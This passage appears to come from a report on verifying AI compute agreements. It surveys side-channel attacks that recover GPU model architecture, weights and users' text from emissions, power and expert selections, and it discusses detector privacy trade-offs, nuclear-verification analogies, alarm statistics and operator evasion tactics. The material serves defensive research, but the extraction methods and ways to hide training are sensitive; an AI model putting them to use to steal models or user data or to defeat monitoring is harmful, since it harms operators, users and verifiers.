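At a security conference in February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues showed in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* that the sensor no longer has to be near the cable. They recorded the radio emissions of five consumer GPUs with an antenna one metre away. On 260 networks that were not in their classifier's training data, they identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and the layers' settings with 94.0%. In tests on one of the GPUs, accuracy for layers was about 87% at five metres and 42% at seven. The method also worked through a concrete wall.

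The targets included variants of BERT, an early language model with the same basic type of layer as current ones. But Xiao and colleagues left multi-GPU models to future work, and in a data centre the emissions of neighbouring chips would probably overlap. For a verifier, their most important finding may be that they could reconstruct the architecture even after reducing their 8 million readings per second to 10,000.

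### Recovering weights

Weights are much harder to recover. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) held a probe directly over the exposed chip of a small GPU for embedded devices and took 20 billion readings per second. They gave the network known inputs and worked out which value of each weight best explained the readings. This typically took 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, and they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network.

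Horvath and colleagues also tested a language model with about a billion weights on a consumer GPU, with an antenna one metre away behind glass. They assumed they already knew seven weights and looked for the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one part of the model, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They consider this a proof of concept that is not yet practical to exploit.

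The method also requires known inputs, and a verifier doesn't normally know what customers are asking. It could send its own requests to a public service, but a busy chip would process them alongside other users' requests. Models adapted from a public model with LoRA may be more exposed, because only a small share of their weights is secret, so an attacker has far fewer to recover.

### Recovering users' text

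The text that a model reads and writes can affect which parts of the model are active, mainly in mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many subnetworks called experts and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, picks 6 of 64 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. The choice depends on the token and its context, so anyone who can see which experts are active learns something about the text.

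Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, exploited this with spying software on the same machine as the model, without a physical probe. On a GPU, they identified private details such as a patient's illness in 99.8% of prompts that followed a known template, and they recovered 82.5% of the tokens in the model's answers. With free-form prompts, they picked the right illness out of 116 only 57–69% of the time with this model, even when they had a direct record of how many tokens each expert had processed.

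They obtained some of this information from GPU performance counters, which showed how many threads (parallel strands of work) each expert used. These counters are far more detailed than the nine that Rahman and Tajdari read once per second. An agreement that permitted "on-chip counters" without further detail could therefore let the verifier learn much more than the operator intended. The agreement should name the counters and specify how often the verifier may read them.

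In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) used a decoder to turn the expert choices back into text. Given a complete record of the choices in all 24 layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens in passages of 32 tokens. For each token, each layer picks 4 of 32 experts, which allows 35,960 combinations, or about 15 bits of information per layer. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes less than 18 bits, so the choices in 24 layers can easily contain enough information to identify a token.

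Nuriyev and Kulp started from the expert choices and measured no physical signal, so the 91.2% does not show what a power probe could achieve. But they point out that if an operator spreads the experts over many GPUs, an observer might only need to see which GPU is active. A verifier with a fast probe on every GPU could see this. In practice, each GPU would usually process many users' tokens together, which would blur the pattern. Ding and colleagues note that even with a single prompt, the model sends tokens to each expert in groups during prefill, so an observer sees only totals.

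### What each level of detail exposes

| Reading | What it has exposed, or could expose | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Power average, one reading per second or slower | When jobs start and stop, and roughly how large they are | Whether it reveals details of the architecture |
| Ordinary on-chip counters, once per second | The type of work and how much memory it uses | Whether they reveal architecture or text |
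| Current in the supply cable, tens of thousands to millions of readings per second | The architecture of small networks, in Maia and colleagues' test at 47,000 readings per second | Large models, weights and text |
| Electromagnetic readings at close range | All weights in one small layer, as Horvath and colleagues showed | Whole models |
| Electromagnetic readings from a distance | Architecture at up to six metres and signs of single weights at one metre | Data centres with many chips |
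| Network contents | Prompts, answers and gradients if the operator does not encrypt them; text from expert choices sent between machines | How much encrypted traffic reveals through its timing and volume |

None of these studies measured what a slow power average reveals, but the meter's data rate limits it. A meter that reports one 16-bit number per second delivers at most 16 bits of information per second. A GPU generating 2,000 tokens per second, at 17.6 bits per token, produces about 35,000 bits per second. Text can't be compressed two-thousandfold, so the meter can't capture all the text the GPU generates. At about 63 MB per year, copying the 16 GB of weights in an eight-billion-parameter model through the meter would take at least 250 years.

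This limit is less reassuring if the verifier reads 10,000 chips separately and they all run copies of the same model, because the readings could then total 630 GB per year. But each reading would still average up to hundreds of trillions of operations, and none of these attacks recovers weights from such averages.

The limit doesn't protect secrets that take few bits to describe. The basic dimensions of a language model, such as its number of layers and their width, fit into a few dozen bits. Slow readings can also help a rival estimate a model's size. One training step takes about 6NB operations for a model that uses all its N weights on each of the B tokens in a batch. Suppose a facility meter shows one-second steps, and the verifier knows that 10,000 chips are each doing about 400 trillion operations per second. Then

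6NB ≈ 10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁸.

If batches contain 4 to 16 million tokens, the model has roughly 40 to 170 billion weights. The meter would also show when the run started and ended and how often it crashed, which could be valuable information in a race between two countries.

### How little detail a verifier needs

The simplest protection is to collect less data. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings per second. But readings at that rate would probably still reveal a model's architecture. Maia and colleagues inferred architectures from only slightly more readings per second, taken from a similar position, and Xiao and colleagues did so with about a quarter as many, though of a different signal.

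A verifier may be able to work with much lower frequencies. The phases of training differ most clearly below 200 Hz, and Rahman and Tajdari recognised most training from one reading of each counter per second. If a model with 80 layers takes 0.23 seconds for a forward pass, each layer takes about 2.9 milliseconds, so the per-layer pattern repeats about 350 times per second. A filter that removed everything above 200 Hz would erase this pattern, but one with a 20 kHz cutoff would keep it. The 200 Hz filter would also let the pattern through if each layer took longer than 5 milliseconds.

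The filter has to act before the sensor digitises the signal. Otherwise, fast changes can reappear as false, slower ones, as they did in Kimpson's recordings, and some of the detail the operator wanted to hide could survive.

Filtering also makes disguised training harder to catch. Gargiulo and Kulp tested thinning only on ordinary work. Their extra rule for detecting LoRA mixed with inference compares frequencies above and below 10 kHz, so it would not work with a 200 Hz filter. Protecting the operator's privacy therefore partly conflicts with detecting disguised training, and these studies don't measure by how much.

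### Releasing features or a yes-or-no answer

The sensor could also process the readings itself and release only a summary. Kimpson's 25 features replace about a million readings per window, and Gargiulo and Kulp's 30 replace almost 50 million. But the researchers chose these features to recognise training, not to protect secrets. One of Gargiulo and Kulp's features, the frequency at which the signal repeats, could help a rival estimate how long each training step takes.

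A stricter sensor would report only whether there is an alarm. If it made one decision per second, like Kimpson's monitor, it would release at most 86,400 bits per day, or about 11 kB. The verifier would have to trust a result it couldn't check and would find it harder to learn what caused an alarm. The operator would have to trust that the device was not secretly sending more.

Deleting the raw recordings would protect the operator against theft and against later methods that extract more from old data, but it would also destroy evidence that could settle a dispute. A possible compromise, based on Cankaya and colleagues' design for network traffic, is for the operator to keep the recordings and the verifier to keep only their hashes.

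| Protection | Does detection still work? | Does it protect secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinning to 38,000 readings per second | Yes, for ordinary work | Probably not the architecture |
| Filtering out everything above 200 Hz | Not tested with a current probe | Not tested |
| Releasing only features | Yes, because the detectors use nothing else | Not tested |
| Releasing only a yes-or-no answer | Yes, if the sensor runs the same detector | Not tested, but it releases very little |
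| Deleting raw recordings | Yes, but disputes are harder to settle | Not tested; it protects only against later misuse |

Some other defences would undermine monitoring. Xiao and colleagues suggest running dummy work alongside the real model, and Nuriyev and Kulp suggest adding work so that all experts look equally busy. An operator that did either to protect its customers could look much like one disguising training.

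Metal shielding is a better option. Horvath and colleagues expect it to stop leakage at a distance, and it wouldn't affect a verifier's probe inside the shield. But it would block an antenna outside, such as one that reads a chip's clock speed. Such an antenna should report only the clock frequency, because Horvath and colleagues found signs of individual weights in emissions at that frequency.

### Code access while the verifier records the reference

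A signature check reveals more than sensor readings, because someone has to inspect the operator's code while the verifier records the reference signature. That code can reveal a proprietary model's architecture and the techniques that make it run fast, though the operator may have little to hide if the model is openly published, like Llama 3 70B.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using neutral or resident inspectors, who would have to keep secrets, or a zero-knowledge check, which reveals to the verifier only whether a claim is true.

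Some of the tools that Scher and Thiergart discuss for other kinds of verification might help here. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that can run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. They discuss it for testing the abilities of AI models, but a similar set-up might confirm that a program performs only inference. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand attack by a state. They also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine confidential material and report only its conclusion, though this depends on favourable developments in AI. Neither tool by itself shows that the monitored chip runs the checked code.

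### What nuclear warhead inspection can teach

Arms-control researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. Yan and Glaser (2015), in *Nuclear Warhead Verification*, explain that treaties between the United States and Russia counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles and other vehicles that carry them. If a future treaty limited the total number of warheads, inspectors would have to check individual warheads without learning secrets about their design.

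Yan and Glaser review two approaches to verifying nuclear warheads. An attribute system checks for general properties, much as a classifier looks for general signs of AI training. According to Science & Global Security's *Next Steps for the Nuclear Warhead Verification Agenda* (2015), research on attribute systems has focused on detecting and characterising the plutonium and highly enriched uranium in warheads. A template system compares an object's radiation with a recording from a reference warhead, much as a signature check compares a chip's readings with recordings of permitted work.

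Both approaches have known weaknesses. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, ask how well an inspector can characterise an object without fully knowing its construction. The same difficulty arises when a classifier is applied to software that was not in its training data. Comparing a warhead with a template avoids some of this difficulty, but is useful only if the reference warhead is genuine.

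Template systems can work with very little data. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a Sandia National Laboratories system that uses only 16 numbers, one for each range of gamma-ray energy. It is based on a system that the Pantex nuclear weapons plant has used since 1994 to identify plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, inside their containers. Experiments showed that this kind of template comparison could work without revealing classified information.

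Warhead inspectors can keep measurements secret with an information barrier, a device that processes the detector's data and shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light. A sensor that released only a yes-or-no answer would protect measurements of AI chips in the same way. As with warheads, both sides would have to inspect the device, because the operator worries that it secretly leaks data and the verifier worries that it is rigged to show a pass.

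The barrier doesn't ensure that the reference warhead is real. If a state supplies a fake for the template, later copies of the fake will match it. Inspectors could take the template from a warhead that has just come off a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. They could also check the warhead's attributes first. They must then make sure nobody swaps or alters the reference between inspections, a practical burden that researchers at Sandia National Laboratories (2015) raised in their review of one proposed system.

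Recording AI chips while they serve real customers would be the closest equivalent to choosing a deployed warhead. But it provides weaker evidence, because a chip can secretly train a model while serving customers, and Kimpson found that even a little training in the reference recording can hide more training later.

The comparison with warheads is weakest on change over time. A warhead's radiation changes slowly and predictably, so a template can remain useful for years. AI operators often change their models and software, and each major change requires a new recording and more access to code, which gives the operator another opportunity to cheat. An operator can also alter a chip's power draw from one second to the next, whereas a warhead's owner can shield or replace the plutonium but can't reprogram it.

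The risk of disclosure also differs, because inspectors would measure a warhead only occasionally but might monitor a chip continuously for years, so small leaks could add up. An information barrier for AI chips would therefore need to limit the total information it released as well as the detail in each reading.

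## From an alarm to a judgement about compliance

When a monitor raises an alarm, the verifier still has to find out what caused it and decide whether the operator broke the agreement.

### What an alarm means

A signature check raises an alarm when a chip does something unlike its declared work, while a classifier raises one when the chip's readings resemble those from AI training. A verifier that runs both can narrow down the possible reasons for an alarm.

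| Signature check | Classifier | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | Undeclared training, or new permitted work that resembles training |
| Alarm | No alarm | An undeclared non-AI job, a software update, or disguised training that the classifier misses |
| No alarm | Alarm | Declared work that the classifier mistakes for training, or hidden training that a corrupted reference conceals |
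| No alarm | No alarm | Declared work, or hidden training that both methods miss |

Every row has at least one innocent explanation. Even undeclared training may be legal if the agreement only limits the size of training runs.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Citing the agency's 2022 glossary, Kimpson explains that such an alarm triggers an investigation but does not necessarily mean that the operator has broken the agreement. The operator may have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declaration.

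### Steps after an alarm

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses, each more costly or intrusive than the one before:

1. The verifier asks the operator for an explanation. Arms-control treaties have used permanent commissions of experts for such questions.
2. It investigates the chips, site or staff concerned more closely, for example by checking more of the declared work. The IAEA often responds to an ambiguous finding by taking a new inventory of a nuclear facility, which is slow and expensive.
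3. It uses methods that would normally be too intrusive. Tests could release more than a yes-or-no answer, and people could read the code. The operator's own employees would do so first, and the verifier's inspectors only if necessary.
4. In an extreme case, it demands that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.
5. The parties that enforce the agreement impose a partial penalty, so that an operator can't build up a serious violation from many ambiguous ones.

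An operator could refuse to cooperate at any of these steps. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier could then presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Either way, the verifier wouldn't have to prove that hidden training took place.

An international verifier would still have to work out who was responsible. A cloud company may not know what a customer is doing, and a government may not know what a company is doing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations, since they can usually detect them sooner than the verifier can. A company or government that fails to report a violation it should have noticed may be complicit.

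### How many alarms a large site would produce

Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 alarms per hour, or 27,000 per day. If an inspector needed an hour for each alarm, about 1,100 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times.

The alarm rate may not hold at a real site, since the chip was idle for most of the test. Kimpson's upper bound for decode is 6.3 alarms per hour, which would mean up to 63,000 per hour across 10,000 busy chips, but the true rate could be close to zero. A commercial site would also run many more kinds of work than Kimpson's test, which used a single small model.

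No one has shown that alarms on different chips are independent. Dependence wouldn't change the average number of alarms, but it would affect their timing. If alarms were independent, they would arrive at a fairly steady rate, with the hourly count usually within about 70 of the average. But chips in a data centre share software, cooling and customer demand, so one software update could set off thousands of alarms at once. The verifier might be able to explain them all together, but could then easily overlook hidden work on a few of those chips.

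### What an alarm is worth when violations are rare

Most alarms can be false even if the detector rarely makes mistakes. Let π be the share of chips that secretly train on a given day, d the chance that the monitor flags such a chip, and f the chance that it flags an honest one. The share of flagged chips that are really training is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

Suppose the monitor catches all hidden training, so d is 1. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, a compliant chip has a 93% chance of triggering at least one alarm in a day, if alarms occur at random times. The table compares this false-alarm rate with lower ones on a site with 10,000 chips.

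| Chance of a false alarm per chip per day | Flagged chips that are training, if 10 chips cheat | Flagged chips that are training, if 1,000 chips cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 1% | 9% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 99.9% |

A large prohibited run needs many chips, so the right-hand column is more relevant to a site that hosts one. But the verifier doesn't know in advance which sites host such runs, and most sites may be compliant. If one site in 1,000 breaks the rules and the verifier wrongly suspects 1% of the compliant ones, about ten out of every eleven sites it suspects will be compliant.

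### Combining evidence over time and across chips

Hidden training usually lasts much longer than one window, so the verifier can wait for more evidence. In Kimpson's test, the check flagged nearly every window of hidden training but only 0.6% of decode windows. A flagged window therefore multiplies the odds of hidden training by about 1/0.006, or 167. If one chip in 1,000 is secretly training, one flagged window raises the probability from 0.1% to 14%, and a second raises it to 97%.

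The second step is valid only if the errors are independent. In Kimpson's recordings, every wrongly flagged decode window was the first of its run, so restarting the same program would probably cause the same error. A verifier that counted ten such errors as independent evidence would become almost certain of a false conclusion.

It can also count how many chips the monitor flags at the same time. With a 0.6% error rate, about 60 of 10,000 honest chips would have a flagged window at any moment. The standard deviation of that number is

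√[n·f(1 − f)·(1 + (n − 1)c)],

where n is the number of chips, f is here the chance of wrongly flagging a window, and c is the correlation between the errors of two chips. If c is zero, the standard deviation is about 8, so 50 additional chips doing hidden training would stand out clearly. If c is only 0.01, it rises to about 78, and the same 50 chips would disappear among the normal fluctuations. A verifier would have to measure this correlation at the actual site, during a period when it could be sure that the operator was honest.

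### Compute accounting

The verifier can add up the chip-hours it has confirmed as permitted and check whether the rest would be enough for a violation, instead of searching for prohibited work. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The verifier doesn't have to confirm every chip-hour, but the share it has to confirm grows with the size of the site.

Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs of 10²⁵ operations, and each H100 in a hidden run could reach half its peak speed, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A run of that size would take about 5.6 million chip-hours.

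| H100s at the site | Chip-hours per year | Share the verifier must account for |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 million | 37% |
| 10,000 | 88 million | 94% |
| 100,000 | 876 million | 99.4% |

An operator with several sites could also split a run among them, using a few unexplained hours at each. Baker and colleagues recommend a safety margin, such as halving the thresholds for separate checks, because small violations can add up.

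A cloud company can make a simple estimate of how much computation a customer has used. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), it would multiply the chips' peak speed by their utilisation, the number of active seconds and the number of chips. This works only if the verifier trusts the cloud company.

For that harder case, Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on the unit that supplies each server, which would show how many hours the chips were active. They also outline three ways to determine how many of those hours the declared work accounts for, which is more difficult.

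One is to assume that the declared work ran efficiently:

explained chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation).

Real utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, so a wrong assumption about it can cause large errors. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest operator achieves 30%, the operator can't explain 40% of its chip-hours. If the verifier assumes 30% and the operator achieves 50%, the operator can use 40% of the explained hours for something else. Baker and colleagues would rather assume a high utilisation and help honest operators reach it.

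The verifier could also estimate the number of operations from power and other readings. Energy alone is a poor guide, as Kimpson and colleagues found for the A100, and a reading can fit more than one workload. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the readings from one server fit either 100 units of workload A or 200 of workload B, while those from a second server fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could run 200 units on each server but declare only 100 units of the other workload on each. The verifier could reject such a declaration as too inefficient, since swapping the declared workloads between the servers would have doubled the output.

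Repeated calculations during training also complicate this method. The agreement could limit them, but banning them would make training considerably less efficient. Inference normally doesn't have this problem.

The remaining option is to count only the hours whose readings match the signature of a confirmed workload. An operator might still fit that workload into fewer hours. Combining signatures with an assumption about efficiency may help, because a change that makes the software run faster than the verifier assumed could also alter its power pattern.

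A bandwidth cap avoids much of this difficulty. Scher and Thiergart point out that if a group of chips can't exchange data fast enough to join a large run, the verifier can exclude all of its chip-hours without knowing how efficiently the chips worked.

### Meters and signatures among the six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work ran as declared, that this work follows the rules, that known chips did no large undeclared work, and that nobody has a large hidden cluster. Electricity meters and physical signatures help only with finding undeclared work on known chips. A cheater would probably exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so excellent meters at declared sites would be of little use against a hidden cluster.

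Each of the six layers combines similar methods for all four tasks, so that one layer can back up another.

| Layer | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that the chips produce of their own work | Existing chips may be insecure |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Total chip use, compared with declared work that the verifier has re-executed | Limited precision and unsolved technical problems |
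| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions and accidental disclosures | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

They treat broad classification of workloads, such as training versus inference, as a supplement to these layers. It is too coarse to check compliance with rules that prohibit only certain kinds of training. The signatures they use for compute accounting are more specific because each one belongs to a particular confirmed workload.

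The layers that rely on people can also protect the sensors. Tampering with thousands of meters would probably involve many employees, any of whom might report it. Large AI projects already involve many people. The GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, the Llama 3 paper lists 529, and the Gemini paper lists 1,254. This protection may weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

### What must accompany the sensors

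A verifier first has to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how hard this becomes as prohibited training requires less computing power. It reports that the research organisation Epoch AI used public sources to identify facilities containing just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although the search covered only large sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to their owners, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily reveal where it is.

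Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the monitoring of known sites. Tracking new chips should remain easier, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory. If that worked, the verifier would have to search only for chips that existed before the agreement.

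At a known site, inspectors would count the chips and check their identifiers. Scher and Thiergart also suggest jointly monitoring the entrances, which has a precedent in the nuclear arms treaty START, and pointing security cameras at the chips. The cameras could show whether someone removed or swapped a chip, or changed its network connections.

The meters need protection too. Baker and colleagues propose putting them in tamper-evident enclosures, which show whether someone has opened them, and inspecting a random sample. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and compare the measured power with the capacity of the cooling system.

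The operator also needs assurance that the sensors aren't being used to spy on it. Both sides could agree on a simple, public design, and the operator could take apart a random sample of sensors. Inspectors could read the data on site under the operator's supervision, as they do in nuclear facilities. Precise accounting might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean producing and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

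### Network taps, re-execution and passive sensors

There is a good case for using network taps and re-execution as the main evidence, because they let the verifier examine the work itself, whereas passive sensors measure only its side effects. If an agreement requires safety tests before a model's release or prohibits certain training data, a power trace can't show whether an operator has complied.

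Re-execution also works well with random samples. With 300 random checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one false job if 1% of the declared jobs are false, however large the site is. This assumes that each check reliably exposes a false job.

But re-execution covers only declared work. An operator might also exaggerate how much computing that work required, for instance by declaring the same job twice. Taps are limited too, because the fastest links between chips often use proprietary hardware that is difficult to tap, and encrypted traffic is useful only if the verifier's equipment has the key. A recorder at the edge of a cluster, like Cankaya and colleagues', also misses work that stays inside the cluster.

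Passive sensors are valuable mainly because they fail for different reasons than other checks do, and they also work with existing chips. A software flaw in a network tap would not affect a coil around a power cable, and the coil could detect training even if the finished model never left the building. But sensors alone may leave too much unexplained, since Kimpson and colleagues' bound on hidden work became tight only with re-execution and several further assumptions.

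The verifier could use sensor alarms to decide which work to re-execute. Suppose that 10,000 chips produced 1,100 alarms per hour, and the verifier reran five minutes of one chip's work for each. This would keep about 92 chips busy, less than 1% of the site, and would be much more practical than sending inspectors to every alarm. Rerunning a job that spans many chips would take more computing. A matching result would show that the declared work ran, but it would not rule out other work running beside it, so the verifier should also compare the time and energy of the two runs. The verifier would still need random checks to catch hidden work that raises no alarm.

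### What is ready in late 2026

Researchers have built detectors that work with a probe on one H200 and classifiers that read on-chip counters on servers with up to eight GPUs. Facility-level detection has so far run only in simulation, as has Cankaya and colleagues' traffic recorder. None of these systems has monitored a commercial data centre whose operator and verifier distrust each other.

Estimates of how soon such systems could be ready differ considerably.

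| Method | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Ansari, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying workloads from high-level measures | Signatures: high feasibility, under 2 years | Suitable sensors and predicted signatures still need research | Deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion |
| Compute accounting | Medium feasibility, under 1 year | Estimates of efficiency and operations still need research | Counting operations on the chip needs 1.5–4 years of research, then 4 years to spread |
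| Re-execution | Medium feasibility, 1–5 years | Needs trusted clusters and better defences against forged records | Cryptographic proof of training is among the least mature methods |

These ratings don't measure quite the same thing. Scher and Thiergart use "high" when they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" when fewer than 200 experts could probably develop the missing technology in a year. They assume a political effort comparable to the US response to the 11 September attacks, describe their assumptions as very optimistic, and have low confidence in most of the estimates. Ansari's "near-term" means a method needs engineering but no fundamental research. Baker and colleagues give no dates, but expect that operators will be able to defeat the technical layers until research advances substantially.

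The main disagreement is over how much research remains. Kimpson's results support Scher and Thiergart's view that existing sensors are good enough for signature checks, at least on one chip. They also support Baker and colleagues' caution, because a small fault in the reference can disable the check. There is still no working system two years after Scher and Thiergart's estimate, but governments have not made the emergency effort that the estimate was based on. Their estimate for compute accounting looks harder to defend, because the measurements on A100s left so much room for hidden work.

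Ansari wrote in April that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp, have since done so, with encouraging results for most disguises. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known sites, where they consider a combination of inspectors, cameras, sensors and re-execution technically sufficient. But they rely on shutting down the chips if the verifier can't resolve its doubts, which would also stop permitted work.

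Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting the systems first, then having leading security experts or intelligence agencies try to defeat them, and only then producing them in large numbers. The published detectors are still in development. So far, the researchers who built them have also designed the disguises used to test them.
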